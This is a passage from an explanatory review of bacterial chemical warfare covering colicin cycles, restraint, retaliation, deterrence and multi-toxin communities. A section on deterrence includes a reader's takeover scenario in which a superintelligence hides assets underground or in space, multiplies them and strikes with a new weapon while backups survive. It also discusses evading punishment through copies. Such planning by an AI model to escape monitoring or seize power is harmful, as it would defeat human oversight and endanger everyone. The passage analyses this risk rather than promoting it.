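| Growth rates | Survivors from equal starting numbers | Survivors with a tenth as many killers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitives fastest, then resistants, then killers | resistants and killers | all three |
| Resistants fastest, sensitives level with killers or slightly faster | resistants | resistants |
| Sensitives and resistants about equal, killers much slower | resistants | resistants and sensitives |

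Only the first row is a rock-paper-scissors cycle, and even there the sensitive strain died out when the strains started in equal numbers. In a mixed droplet, nearly every sensitive cell is close to a killer, whereas the week-long plate experiment began with separate droplets of each strain. With fewer killers, resistant cells could form dense barriers that kept some sensitive cells out of the toxin's reach.

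The toxin's range also mattered. Weber and colleagues estimated it at about 125 micrometres, and their simulations suggest that all three strains could survive if they started in equal numbers and the range were about 50 micrometres. In the simulations, the number of killers compatible with coexistence is inversely proportional to the toxin's range raised to the power 2.46. Cutting the range from 125 to 50 micrometres therefore allows between nine and ten times as many killers.

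The simulations also produced coexistence without a cycle, even when killers grew fastest, provided the killers started out rare. But the simulations show coexistence only over two days at the edge of a colony. Even at the most favourable starting ratio, only 24% of simulations of the cyclic strains kept all three, and Weber and colleagues expect the sensitives to dominate eventually because they spread fastest.

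### How much killing pays

Killers that make too much toxin might reduce their own success. Gerardin, Springer and Kishony (2016), in *A competitive trade-off limits the selective advantage of increased antibiotic production*, tested this on agar. They spread about 2,000 sensitive cells per square centimetre, with either 2 or 20 each of killers and resistant cells. They used low doses of mitomycin C, the drug that switches on colicin genes, to control how much toxin the killers made, and measured success by the final ratio of killers to resistant cells.

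The killers did best at an intermediate dose of toxin. Above that dose, more toxin still made killer colonies larger, but resistants gained more, because a wider killing zone was more likely to contain a resistant colony and left that colony more food. The burden of making toxin does not explain the killers' relative decline, since their colonies kept getting larger. When Gerardin and colleagues simulated the contest without that burden, the killers' advantage over resistants still peaked at an intermediate level of toxin.

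This is a direct measurement of the feedback in Frean and Abraham's equations. A killer that destroys too many sensitives helps the resistants, which then displace it. Killers also did worse when there were more of them, because a resistant cell was then more likely to land near one.

The drug affected all the killers on a plate equally, though, so the experiment did not test restrained killers against more aggressive ones. The experiment by Liao and colleagues didn't either. Liao and colleagues suggest that survival of the weakest could stop bacteria from evolving ever deadlier toxins, but whether it does depends on how a deadlier mutant fares against its own relatives.

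### How restraint can evolve

Restraint means attacking or spreading less aggressively than one could. *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community* (Nahum, Harding and Kerr, 2011) explains why restraint is hard to evolve. Suppose that a mutant rock displaces scissors faster than ordinary rock does. A population of only these mutants would be smaller, because fewer scissors would be left to displace paper, and the extra paper would displace rock. But in a mixed population, only the mutants gain the extra space taken from scissors, while the extra paper attacks both kinds of rock equally, so the mutants replace the restrained type.

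When migration is limited, offspring stay close to their parents, so aggressive rock mutants live mostly beside one another and suffer the effects of their own aggression. Their patch expands quickly and uses up the scissors around it, which had been holding off paper. Patches of restrained rock last longer because they still have scissors next to them. Although aggressive rock outcompetes restrained rock within a patch, aggressive patches die out more often.

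Prado and Kerr (2008) tested this in *The Evolution of Restraint in Bacterial Biofilms Under Nontransitive Competition*, using a simulation of killer, sensitive and resistant *E. coli*. Each resistant cell has its own death rate, which mutations can change by up to 0.001 at a time, according to Kovacs's student report on the model, *Varying spatial dependence in the evolution of bacterial biofilms under nontransitive competition* (2015). Prado and Kerr simulated all three strains together and resistants alone, each with local and with global interaction. In three of these four cases, the resistants' death rate fell quickly towards the lowest value allowed. It stayed higher only when all three strains were present and interacted locally. Killers can also evolve to be less toxic than the maximum the model allows.

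(Kovacs tried to reproduce the result and failed, probably because of errors in the code. The runs also lasted only about ten updates per site, which leaves very little time for evolution, so this is weak evidence against the original.)

Nahum and colleagues then looked for restraint in living bacteria. They focused on the resistant strain, for which restraint means slow growth. Later mutations can often make up for the burden of resistance, so the strain had ample opportunity to evolve faster growth.

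They grew the bacteria in plastic plates with 96 small wells, each a tiny shaken flask. Every 12 hours, they diluted each well 40-fold into fresh broth. Each well also had a one in three chance of receiving a droplet from another well. They compared three treatments, with five replicates of each:

- all three strains, with droplets coming only from the four adjoining wells;
- all three strains, with droplets coming from any well;
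- resistants alone, with droplets coming only from adjoining wells.

After 36 transfers, or 18 days, the researchers took eight resistant samples from each replicate and grew each one against the original resistant strain. Samples from the first treatment competed worst. Those from the other two did significantly better and were similar to each other. So slow growth evolved only with both the full cycle and local migration, as the simulation had predicted.

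Nahum and colleagues checked several other possible explanations. The resistants had gone through similar numbers of cell divisions in all treatments, so those in the first treatment had not simply had less time to evolve. None had become sensitive again. Local migration by itself could not explain the result either, because the resistants grown alone also had local migration.

The other two strains may also have slowed the spread of faster mutants by splitting the resistants into patches, an explanation that is harder to rule out. To measure this effect, Nahum and colleagues simulated resistants alone but confined them to the same changing patches that resistants occupied in a full community. In this patches-only simulation, a fast mutant had no effect on how long its patch survived. After 100 cycles, the resistants had evolved faster growth than those in the full community, but slower growth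 than resistants whose patches were mixed. By 400 cycles, they had caught up with the mixed population, while resistants in the full community still grew more slowly. Barriers between patches therefore only delay the evolution of fast growth, whereas the feedback continues to hold it back. The experiment with living bacteria was short, so this delay probably explains some of the difference it found.

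Researchers agree that restraint evolves in these models but disagree about which level of selection explains it. Nahum and colleagues think the process can be described both as selection favouring restrained groups over aggressive ones and as restraint helping relatives, who tend to live nearby. Mansfield had earlier rejected the idea that selection among whole communities produces restraint. In Mansfield's simulations, measurements of stability showed no sign of such selection, and individuals in unstable communities could do as well as identical ones in stable communities.

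The feedback can also arise without a cycle of three. Nahum and colleagues give the example of a predator or parasite that depends on its victims for food. In the simplest equations, its population settles at β/λ, where β is the victims' birth rate and λ is the attack rate, so halving the attack rate doubles the number of attackers. A more aggressive attacker still displaces a restrained one in a mixed population. Experiments with hosts and parasites have found that limited dispersal favours less harmful parasites, as expected from the same argument. Colicin killers, however, compete with their victims and do not need them as food, so they benefit from restraint through what the surviving victims do to others.

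### What breaks restraint

Mixing removes the penalty for aggression. Nahum and colleagues showed this in a simulation where, at the start of each cycle, they shuffled the wells that contained only resistants. The killers and sensitives stayed in place, and everything else remained local. The resistants evolved faster growth anyway, because a fast mutant no longer stayed beside the killers it was using up. It could move to a place with plenty of killers and leave a restrained strain exposed to the sensitives. As mobility rises, restraint may well fail before the three types reach the critical mobility at which they stop coexisting.

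Even with limited migration, mutants can invade a restrained population and spread before the feedback reaches them. In one simulation, Nahum and colleagues introduced a small patch of fast-growing resistants and recorded the grid every 20 cycles. The mutants displaced the restrained resistants next to them and kept spreading for several snapshots. Then they eliminated the neighbouring killers and died out.

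That mutant failed because it ran out of killers before it had reached enough restrained patches elsewhere. Roughly, aggression spreads if each aggressive patch takes over more than one restrained patch on average before it dies out, just as an infection spreads if each patient infects more than one other person. Aggression will eventually disappear if that average is 0.8 and will probably spread if it is 1.5, even though every aggressive patch still dies out. A few long-distance migrants could raise the average above one by carrying mutants to new patches early. A slow enemy could have the same effect because the mutants would have more time to spread before it arrived.

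## Retaliation and deterrence

Resistant strains that grow slowly do so whoever their neighbours are. Many weapons, by contrast, are used only when something triggers them. The cell stays harmless until something damages it or its food changes, so the amount of killing depends on circumstances and on what the neighbours do.

### Holding fire

In *Nutrient-responsive regulation determines biodiversity in a colicin-mediated bacterial community* (2014), Hol, Voges and colleagues grew killer, sensitive and resistant *E. coli* in 85 chambers, each a tenth of a millimetre across, linked by corridors. The sensitive cells barely grew on amino acids or a rich broth, but on glucose they multiplied within 20 micrometres of growing killers, and all three strains coexisted.

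The killers were still making toxin. Once growth levelled off, about half had switched on their colicin genes in glucose, compared with about a quarter in the broth. But a regulatory protein called CsrA inhibited the lysis gene, so most of the toxin stayed inside the cells. When Hol and colleagues used a mutant killer that could not suppress toxin release, diversity collapsed even in food that would otherwise have supported all three strains.

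This coexistence involved no rock-paper-scissors cycle, because the killers seldom used their weapon. It lasts only while the food limits how often they use it. In the broth, the three strains could survive together only at a distance. When the killers started about 13 millimetres from the other two strains, an empty strip several hundred micrometres wide formed between the two groups.

### Attacks that arm the enemy

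Damage is a more dangerous trigger for retaliation. A colicin that cuts DNA sets off the SOS response in the cells it reaches. If those cells carry a colicin plasmid, the response also switches on their own toxin, so attacking another colicin producer can bring a stronger counterattack.

*The Weak Shall Inherit* used light-producing genes, attached to the switches that control colicin production, to measure how strongly each of two colicins triggers production of the other. Small doses of colicin E7, a potent DNA-cutting toxin, raised the activity of the colicin A switch about a hundredfold. Colicin A, a weaker toxin that punches pores, raised the activity of the E7 switch only 1.5-fold. This difference probably explains why the strain with the weaker toxin won in shaken broth. On plates, the two strains held separate territories throughout the experiment, though the paper's simulations suggest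 that one would eventually displace the other.

Gonzalez, Sabnis and colleagues (2018), in *Costs and benefits of provocation in bacterial warfare*, used models and experiments to find out when a bacterial strain benefits from provoking a rival. When only two strains fought, the provoked strain responded with much more toxin and badly damaged the provoker. With three or more strains, provocation could benefit the provoker, because the provoked strains wiped each other out.

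Dunning's *Bacteria can 'divide and conquer' to vanquish their enemies* describes one of the experiments, in which three toxin-producing strains shared a colony and one was resistant to the toxins of the other two. The resistant strain took over only if its own toxin provoked the others.

So provoking a rival harmed the provoker when two strains fought, and a protected provoker won when three did, but the strains did not coexist in either case. Retaliation backfires on the retaliators because DNA damage from any source triggers it, and the toxin then hits whichever cells are nearby. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that doctors could use low doses of certain antibiotics to set strains against one another.

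### Cells with nothing left to lose

A cell dies when it releases colicin. In *The Evolution of Mass Cell Suicide in Bacterial Warfare*, Granato and Foster (2020) found that most cells in a strain can still retaliate this way, and explained why evolution allows it.

Researchers exposed a bacterial strain carrying colicin E2 to colicin E8, another toxin that cuts DNA. They used two fluorescent signals to distinguish cells that killed themselves from cells that the foreign toxin killed. A green protein showed that a cell had switched on its colicin genes, and a red dye entered only cells whose envelopes had burst. Cells killed by the foreign toxin did not take up the dye.

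The response was most common at an intermediate dose. In undiluted fluid from the E8 culture, most cells died before they could respond, and only 6% burst. In fluid diluted to 1%, about 85% burst. At a still lower concentration, more cells recovered and only 22% burst. When the two strains grew as neighbouring colonies, bursting peaked a short distance in from the edge. In a thin colony, 76% of cells burst at the edge facing the other strain, 97% about half a millimetre further in, and under 1% beyond 1.2 millimetres.

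Granato and Foster then repeated the 1% treatment on cells that could not burst in this way because they lacked the colicin plasmid. Most of these cells died too. The cells that burst would therefore almost certainly have died anyway, so they lost almost nothing by bursting. Even a small benefit to the relatives behind them is enough for natural selection to favour bursting.

Retaliation immediately damaged both colonies. The retaliating colony lost nearly all the cells along its front, which greatly slows its expansion, but released a large amount of toxin towards the attacker. The experiment measured how many cells burst and did not follow the colonies until one won. Not every toxin provokes this response. Colicin E1, which punches pores, did not activate the E2 strain's colicin genes.

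### Firing back at the point of impact

Other bacteria fight by contact, using the type VI secretion system, a spring-loaded needle that injects toxins into an adjacent cell. *Vibrio cholerae*, the cholera bacterium, fires its needles in random directions. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common cause of hospital infections, fires back from the spot where another cell's needle has hit it.

In *The evolution of tit-for-tat in bacteria via the type VI secretion system*, Smith, Brodmann and colleagues (2020) simulated bacteria growing on a surface, where some attacked at random and others fired only when hit. Retaliators that fired once for each hit usually lost because they always fired second. Those that fired twice for each hit beat random attackers at every firing rate and cell density tested.

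If two hits kill a cell and every retaliatory shot lands, firing back once leaves each cell with one hit, and the attacker still shoots first in the next exchange. Firing back twice kills the attacker after the retaliator has taken only one hit. But if a single hit kills, the retaliator may never get to respond, and in the simulations firing twice then worked no better than firing once.

Retaliators also save energy by firing only when they have a target, and they aim better. Their aim mattered more than the energy they saved. When Smith and colleagues made the retaliators fire from random points, random attackers beat them unless firing took a great deal of energy.

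The researchers then filmed living *Pseudomonas* among *Vibrio*. At 500 sites, the *Pseudomonas* cells fired an average of twice in five minutes, and up to six times, while *Vibrio* never fired repeatedly from one site. This supports the model's account of how retaliation works, though the films did not show which species would win in the long run.

In the model, strong retaliators beat random attackers. But unarmed cells can beat retaliators, because they never trigger the retaliators' weapon and do not have the burden of carrying one. Random attackers in turn beat unarmed cells, so for some settings the three strategies form a cycle. Retaliation could then help sustain diversity, if the other conditions for a cycle hold.

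Experiments confirm that retaliation mainly harms armed strains. George, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Initiation of H1-T6SS dueling between Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, mixed *Pseudomonas* with *Vibrio* and recovered about a hundred times fewer *Vibrio* cells when the *Vibrio* had working needles than when it didn't.

The reflex also misfires against sister cells. *Pseudomonas* has a second needle system, and George and colleagues found that when it hits a sister cell, the sister fires back. These exchanges normally do little harm because sisters are immune to one another's toxins. But cells engineered to lack one immunity gene and its matching toxin survived three to five times better when their second needle system was also disabled.

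*Kin cell lysis is a danger signal that activates antibacterial pathways* (LeRoux, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2015) describes a different alarm that works at a distance. The contents of burst *Pseudomonas* cells led survivors throughout the population, including those no needle had touched, to make more weapons. Rivals without working needles did not trigger this response. *Pseudomonas* killed armed rivals more efficiently than unarmed ones, so here too one side gained an advantage.

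### Reflex and deterrence

In all these cases, retaliation follows an attack, whereas deterrence prevents one and requires an attacker that foresees the response and changes its plans. The retaliator needs no foresight. An automatic response may even deter better than a deliberate one, because the retaliator cannot decide to hold back.

Evolution can produce something like deterrence without foresight. In *The evolution of strategy in bacterial warfare via the regulation of bacteriocins* (2021), Niehus, Oliveira and colleagues simulated pairs of bacterial strains that could adjust their toxin production in response to food, crowding or damage. When strains that responded to damage met only one another, they evolved to invest 1% of their resources in toxin at first and 73% once attacked. Neither strain attacked first, so neither retaliated, and both grew to large numbers.

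That peace depended on everyone following the same kind of strategy. When Niehus and colleagues let all three kinds compete, retaliators still did best, but they did so by winning fights. They typically attacked hard until the rival was nearly gone, then switched the toxin off to save energy. In contests too short for this saving to matter, they lost their advantage over the other regulated strategies. In a simpler version of the model without triggers, very effective toxins could lead to an arms race and then extinction. The model assumes that strains are completely mixed within each patch, so it may miss truces that depend on distance.

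Attackers can also evolve to avoid provoking retaliation. *The Weak Shall Inherit* notes that 13 of 22 known colicins kill by punching pores, which tends to provoke only a mild response, and suggests that selection favours such toxins. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Dual Function of Antibiotics* proposes that a species might switch to a less valuable food to avoid triggering a rival's antibiotic. This would be close to deterrence, but the restraint would come from selection over many generations instead of foresight. The idea is still mostly a hypothesis, and a toxin that avoids provoking its victims can still kill them.

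### When an attack does not pay

For an attacker that can calculate, the condition is simple. Let *G* be the gain from an unpunished attack, *L* the loss if the attacker is punished, and *p* the chance that others identify and punish it. The attack is unprofitable on average when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*,

which is the same as *p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*). With *G* = 10 and *L* = 40, *p* must exceed 0.2. At exactly 0.2, the expected loss and the expected gain are both 8.

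The formula applies only if punishment cancels the gain. If the attacker keeps what it took, the condition becomes *pL* > *G*, and *p* must exceed 0.25. Identifying the attacker is also not enough to deter it. If others identify the attacker half the time but punish it in only 30% of those cases, *p* is 0.15 and the attacker still gains on average.

Deterrence fails completely for agents like Granato and Foster's doomed cells. An agent that is about to be destroyed anyway has almost nothing to lose, so *L* is close to zero, and attacking is worthwhile if it has any chance of success.

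### Can rivals keep the peace without a ruler?

Security experts often assume that attackers have the advantage. After failing to kill Margaret Thatcher with a bomb in 1984, the IRA said that it had to be lucky only once, while its targets had to be lucky always. If attackers generally do have the advantage, striking first is the safest course, and only a dominant power can keep order.

Naci Cankaya, who works on monitoring AI hardware, argued against this view in 2026. Cankaya argued that a world where power is spread among many rivals can be stable if attackers expect to be detected and punished. The aim is to arrange the gains, losses and chance of detection so that attacking is against an attacker's own interest, and to make sure would-be attackers know it.

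Part of the argument comes from cryptography, where Aumann and Lindell studied "covert" adversaries, who cheat only if they are likely to get away with it. In their model, a participant who cheats with probability *q* is caught with probability at least ε*q*. The deterrence factor ε is therefore the minimum chance that an actual cheat is caught, and it takes the place of *p* in the inequality if punishment always follows detection.

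The other part comes from computer security, where David Bianco reversed the IRA's reasoning by pointing out that an intruder has to avoid notice at every step. Suppose each step of an attack has an independent 5% chance of exposing the attacker. Four steps give a total chance of exposure of 19%, just below the threshold of 0.2, and five give 23%, just above it. Large attacks tend to need more steps and more participants, any of whom might expose the plan, so the most damaging attacks may be the easiest to deter. Defenders can strengthen deterrence by keeping their detection methods secret.

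Cankaya accepts that some actors attack out of spite, over old grievances, or because they misjudge the odds. A peaceful order can survive them if enough of the others keep cooperating and punishing. If too few do, everyone has reason to attack, and that state can also sustain itself.

One reader commented on the essay that this reasoning fails for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The reasoning assumes that victims can survive an attack and that others can punish the attacker and monitor everything that matters. A superintelligence, or someone controlling one, might first move some of its assets underground or into space, out of its rivals' sight. It could then multiply them rapidly and attack once it had invented a new weapon, and retaliation would matter little to it if its backups survived.

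Each of these possibilities changes a term in the inequality. Hidden backups reduce *L*, and secret preparations reduce *p*. A weapon that ends the contest leaves nobody to punish the attacker, so *p* falls almost to zero while *G* becomes enormous, and no ordinary penalty can offset the change.

The objection is strong if such a build-up can stay hidden until it is too late. Whether it can is the main point in dispute, because moving factories underground or into space is a large operation with many steps, and Cankaya expects monitoring to catch projects like this. The reader allows that deterrence might work before superintelligence exists, or if less capable AI systems agreed to prevent anyone from building it. On this view, rivals would have to detect and stop the preparations, because punishing an attack afterwards would be too late.

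### First strikes, false blame and copies

A first strike can remove the means of retaliation. With the same gain and loss as before, an attack has an expected result of −15 if *p* is 0.5. If a surprise attack disables the punishers 70% of the time, *p* drops to 0.15 and the expected result rises to +2.5. Deterrence depends on how much of the capacity to retaliate survives the first strike. Similarly, firing back twice helped Smith and colleagues' simulated retaliators only when a single hit did not kill them.

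An agent with nothing to gain from attacking may still strike first out of fear. Suppose it would lose 15 by striking first and 100 if its rival struck first, and that striking first would remove the danger of being attacked. Waiting is then as bad as attacking if the chance of being attacked is 15%, and worse if the chance is higher. The rival can reason in the same way, and each side's preparations make the other's fear more reasonable. The political scientist Robert Jervis described a related problem, the security dilemma, in which rivals mistake defensive measures for offensive ones. It is worst when attacking is easier than defending and the two kinds of preparation look alike.

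False attribution weakens deterrence because agents that did not attack can be punished anyway. If an agent that holds back still has a 10% chance of being punished, restraint has an expected result of −4, and attacking is worse than restraint only if *p* exceeds 0.28, up from 0.2. If the chance of false blame is 30%, *p* must exceed 0.44. An attacker can also gain by framing another agent, since this lowers its own chance of punishment and may start a fight between two rivals, much as Gonzalez and colleagues' provoker did. *Pseudomonas* also retaliates by mistake. Smith and colleagues note that an antibiotic, or the appendages that other bacteria use to transfer DNA, can trigger its counterattack. Waiting for better evidence reduces such mistakes but gives a real attacker more time.

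*L* is hard to estimate for agents that can be copied. If punishment destroys one copy and the others continue the same task, the loss might fall from 40 to 4, and *p* would have to exceed 0.71 to deter an attack. A killer strain is similar, because its relatives survive when some cells burst. But if all the copies depend on one access key, revoking it stops them all at once. The loss might then be 400, which would deter an attack even if *p* were only 0.03. Whether copying protects an attacker therefore depends on whether punishment can reach the copies together and whether the attacker cares about losing any particular one.

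## Many weapons, many defences and third parties

A contest over one toxin involves only three types, but many bacteria face several toxins at once. *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia, has multiple toxin systems. *Epidemiological dynamics of bacteriocin competition and antibiotic resistance* notes that bacterial strains with different combinations of toxin and immunity genes commonly coexist. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* can make three classes of toxin, each with several subtypes. *Spatial structure maintains diversity of pyocin inhibition in household Pseudomonas aeruginosa* describes strains that each make their own combination.

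The number of possible strains grows quickly with the number of toxins, because a strain can make, resist or be sensitive to each one. Szabó counts nine types for two toxins in *Competing associations*. Fourteen toxins allow 3¹⁴, or about 4.8 million.

### Fourteen toxins on one grid

Czárán, Hoekstra and Pagie extended the single-toxin lattice model to many toxins in *Chemical warfare between microbes promotes biodiversity* (2002). A strain kills a neighbour if it makes any toxin to which the neighbour is sensitive. Making toxins and resisting them both slow growth. Mutation and recombination (the exchange of genes between cells) can add or remove toxins and resistances, so new strains keep appearing. In effect, each toxin has its own rock-paper-scissors cycle, and all of them run at once on the same grid.

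If strains were random combinations, with each of the three states equally likely, almost every pair would include a strain that could kill the other. For one toxin, the chance that neither strain kills the other is 7/9. For fourteen toxins it is (7/9)¹⁴, or 3%, and in about 65% of pairs each strain could kill the other. A population that settles down must therefore be far from random. The simulations led to two kinds of outcome.

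In the "frozen" state, which arises when the population starts with little diversity of toxins, a few highly toxic strains carry all the toxins present. In the "hyperimmunity" state, many toxins persist, but most strains make few or none of them and resist most or all of them. Many strains coexist, and the mix keeps changing while the overall pattern stays the same. Hyperimmunity appears straight away if the population starts with enough different toxins, and a frozen population can eventually become hyperimmune.

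This direction of change makes sense because a strain that makes ten toxins wastes effort on nine of them if all its neighbours resist those nine. A mutant that stops making the nine but keeps its resistance to them grows faster and is just as safe. But it can't safely lose its resistance to a toxin that a neighbour still makes.

Natural *E. coli* populations look more like hyperimmunity than like the three-type cycle, because most of their strains are resistant and few are sensitive. No single toxin can wipe out a population whose strains are sensitive to different toxins, but copies of one AI model tend to share the same weaknesses.

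The model still matches *E. coli* only loosely, because it treats the toxins as separate systems. In *E. coli*, losing a single receptor, BtuB, blocks all nine E colicins, so broad resistance may carry a much smaller fitness penalty than the model assumes.

A variety of weapons also helps coexistence less when one attacker has them all. *Multiplicity of type 6 secretion system toxins limits the evolution of resistance* examines *Acinetobacter baylyi*, which injects toxins into neighbouring *E. coli*. In models and experiments, combinations of toxins drove resistant lineages extinct before they became common.

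Suppose one cell in ten million resists a given toxin, and resistance to each toxin arises independently. A population of a billion then has about 100 cells that resist any one toxin, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance of having a cell that resists two given toxins. In the three-type cycle, resistants are the only check on killers, so an attacker with enough different toxins could remove that check.

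### Shielded by neutral neighbours

A strain can survive near attackers it can't resist if something harmless lies between them. Zapién-Campos, Olmedo-Álvarez and Santillán (2015), in *Antagonistic interactions are sufficient to explain self-assemblage of bacterial communities*, studied this with data on 78 strains, mostly of the genus *Bacillus*, from five sites in a shallow Mexican pond. An earlier survey had tested every strain against every other, in more than 6,000 combinations.

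The attacks mostly followed a hierarchy. The most aggressive strain had 38 more victims than attackers, and the most vulnerable had 26 more attackers than victims. Attacks were also more frequent between strains from different sites than between those from the same site, although physical and chemical conditions were much the same across the pond.

Zapién-Campos and colleagues used these results to simulate the strains on a grid of 200 by 200 sites, starting with 50 scattered colonies of each. At each step, a strain could spread into an empty neighbouring site, and an attacker could clear a site next to its own. All strains grew equally fast, and cells died only when a neighbour attacked them.

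All 78 strains survived. After about 200 steps the patches stopped changing, and patches of neutral strains separated the most vulnerable strains from the most aggressive ones. These neutral strains could resist the aggressive strains and did not attack the vulnerable ones. When the researchers shuffled the whole grid every ten steps, the vulnerable strains died out, mostly after the first few shuffles.

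This is weaker than coexistence in the sense used so far. Nothing in these runs helps a rare strain recover, and a vulnerable patch lasts only because no attacker touches it. The simulation does show that attacks alone could produce the pattern in the pond, where strains from the same site seldom attack one another. But the pattern could also arise because bacteria from one site are more likely to be close relatives, and relatives often share immunity genes.

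Shielding also depends on how far toxins reach. In simulations in *Landscapes of Biochemical Warfare*, several species coexisted when toxins spread only a little, but very few did when toxins spread far. Small random differences determined which species survived. The paper attributes much of the diversity to "defensive alliances", groups of species that together can keep out an invader that would displace some of them if they were alone.

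### A third party that destroys the toxin

Neutral neighbours protect a strain only by being in the way, so mixing ends the protection. Some bacteria instead protect their neighbours by breaking down a toxin with an enzyme. Kelsic, Zhao and colleagues (2015), in *Counteraction of antibiotic production and degradation stabilizes microbial communities*, found that this protection can keep even a completely mixed community stable.

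Their main model has three species, each with its own antibiotic. A kills B, B kills C, and C kills A. To kill C without dying, B has to survive C's antibiotic. It does this by destroying the antibiotic around it, which also protects any A nearby, whereas in the usual rock-paper-scissors model B's resistance protects only B. In this model, C likewise protects B from A, and A protects C from B, so each species protects the one that kills it.

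If A becomes too common, it kills more of B, which was protecting A from C. It also destroys more of B's antibiotic, which allows C to multiply. Both effects reduce A's numbers.

With pairwise killing, A's survival depends directly only on the number of C. When A becomes common, C can't recover until A has reduced B, and by then A has overshot. Degradation adds a quicker penalty for being common, because A's abundance protects C immediately.

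Kelsic and colleagues express this in a short formula. Cells land at random positions in each generation. A sensitive cell dies if at least one producer of the antibiotic is close enough to kill it and no degrader is close enough to save it. The probability of this is

*e*^(−K_D × *d*) × (1 − *e*^(−K_P × *p*)),

where *p* and *d* are the shares of producers and degraders, K_P is the strength of production and K_D the strength of degradation. The first factor is the chance that no degrader is in range, and the second is the chance that at least one producer is.

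For example, suppose K_P is 12, K_D is 3, and the three species grow equally fast. If each species makes up a third of the population, 36% of each is killed every generation. The table shows what happens over one generation if A starts with half the population instead.

| Species | Starting share | Killed, with degradation | Next share, with degradation | Next share, without degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
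| A | 50% | 45% | 45.6% | 65.6% |
| B | 25% | 47% | 21.9% | 1.6% |
| C | 25% | 21% | 32.6% | 32.8% |

With degradation, A's share falls at once, but without it A gains even more and B nearly disappears. If the three species start with nearly equal shares, the shares spiral in towards equality with degradation and spiral outwards without it.

The formula also explains why the most stable communities have strong production and moderate degradation. At equal shares in this example, 98% of positions are within range of a producer, so adding more producers kills hardly any more cells. Only 63% are within range of a degrader, so changing the number of degraders has a large effect. The model reduces to ordinary resistance if degradation is too weak, and if it is too strong, the antibiotics have little effect and the fastest-growing species wins.

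"Mixed" could be misleading, because each cell still has particular neighbours while the antibiotics act. But Kelsic and colleagues also modelled a chemostat, a stirred vessel with a constant flow of fresh nutrients, using equations that don't include positions. The three species coexisted there too, either at fixed numbers or in regular cycles. In the model with random positions, coexistence was possible even when one species grew three times as fast as another.

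In mixed conditions, this mechanism needs at least two antibiotics. With only one, two of the three species always respond to it in the same way, so the slower-growing of the two dies out. Killers in a shaken flask have the same problem, because resistants share their immunity and outgrow them.

### Why free riders do not always win

Kalin Vetsigian, one of the researchers, told the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery that both making and degrading antibiotics "can be viewed as public goods". Free riders can exploit public goods, so Kelsic and colleagues added mutants that stopped either making or degrading antibiotics and grew slightly faster as a result.

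Mutants that stopped degrading an antibiotic became sensitive to it and could invade only if their growth advantage was large. Among mutants that stopped producing an antibiotic, only those of the fastest-growing species could invade with a small advantage. These mutants replaced their parent species. The resulting community, with three species and two antibiotics, resisted further free riders.

Ocean bacteria face the same pressure from hydrogen peroxide, which is poisonous to many microbes. Stubbendieck, Vargas-Bautista and Straight (2016), in *Bacterial Communities*, describe how *Prochlorococcus* lost the gene for breaking peroxide down and relies on its neighbour *Synechococcus* to do so. If *Synechococcus* lost the gene too, both would die, so selection preserves the gene in *Synechococcus*.

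### How far the evidence goes

Kelsic and colleagues looked for three-way protection among soil bacteria of the genus *Streptomyces*. They grew pairs of species a centimetre apart, then covered the plate with sensitive *E. coli* that glowed. In 54 combinations, one species cleared a large zone of *E. coli*. Judging by changes in the zone's shape, the other species often weakened the attack and rarely strengthened it. Experiments with drugs that block one family of degrading enzymes confirmed that degradation was part of the cause. These tests show that degraders protect their neighbours, but the evidence for lasting coexistence comes from the models.

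*A three-species synthetic community model* describes an experiment with an attacker, a resistant species and a sensitive one. The resistant species helped the sensitive one survive, and the effect appeared within 30 minutes. But the sensitive species also became tolerant when it was alone with the attacker, so the third party was not its only protection. Such a short test also provides little evidence about long-term coexistence.

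Protection does not stabilise every network. Kelsic and colleagues sampled random networks of up to six species and five antibiotics. All the stable networks included degraders, but the share of networks that were stable could be small. *Antibiotic-mediated interactions underlying microbial diversity* suggests that a producer, a sensitive species and a degrader, combined with a cyclic pattern of attacks, are enough for stable coexistence in a mixed population.

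### Interactions that pairs cannot reveal

Ecologists call degradation a higher-order interaction because a third type changes how two others affect each other. A degrader makes each producer less dangerous, which testing the producer and its victim alone would not reveal. In an ordinary chain of effects, where A kills B and B kills C, A also helps C, but each surviving B is as dangerous to C as before.

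The standard pairwise model is the Lotka–Volterra equation. Each type's growth rate is its rate when alone plus separate contributions from its own crowding and from each other type. In *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games*, Çelik, Isoldi and colleagues (2026) asked what the signs of these contributions imply when their sizes are unknown. For some patterns of helping and harming, no choice of sizes gives a stable equilibrium with every type present. They call these patterns impossible ecologies.

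The simplest case is two species that would each die out alone but help each other. If the help is too weak to sustain them, both die out. If it is strong enough, there is a tipping point above which they make each other grow without limit. Among three species there are four such patterns, apart from trivial cases. In September 2026, Çelik and colleagues completed the proof that eleven suspected four-species patterns are impossible too.

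All these patterns include species that cannot survive alone. When species can all grow alone and limit their own numbers, they always coexist stably if their interactions are weak enough. Colicin strains can all grow alone, so the signs of their interactions do not by themselves rule out coexistence, which depends on how strong the attacks are.

Çelik and colleagues also proved that higher-order interactions can remove all these obstacles. For any growth rates and pairwise effects, adding suitable terms that depend on the product of two or three abundances can create a stable equilibrium with all species present.

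Their example has four species that die out alone and help one another. When all four have the same abundance *x*, the pairwise model gives each a growth rate of −1 + 5*x*. Above *x* = 0.2 they grow forever, and below it they die out. The added term lets each pair of species jointly hold back growth, which changes the rate to

−1 + 5*x* − 4*x*².

This is zero at *x* = 0.25 and at *x* = 1. Between those values the species grow, and above 1 they shrink, so they settle at 1. Below 0.25 they still die out, which is consistent with the theorem because it guarantees recovery only from small disturbances.

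The theorem does not show that such interactions are likely. In the proof, the extra terms are chosen after the pairwise effects are known, so that they cancel each species' growth at the desired point and return the populations to that point after a disturbance. There is no reason to expect exactly those terms in nature. The random networks of Kelsic and colleagues are better evidence of how often third parties help, and many of those networks were unstable.

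### Odd and even cycles

With more types, a cycle can also have more than three members, and the outcome can depend on whether that number is odd or even. *Effect of Parity in Cyclically Competing Communities* (Murdie, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a well-mixed population where each species suppresses only the next one in the cycle. α is the strength of this suppression relative to each species' crowding of itself.

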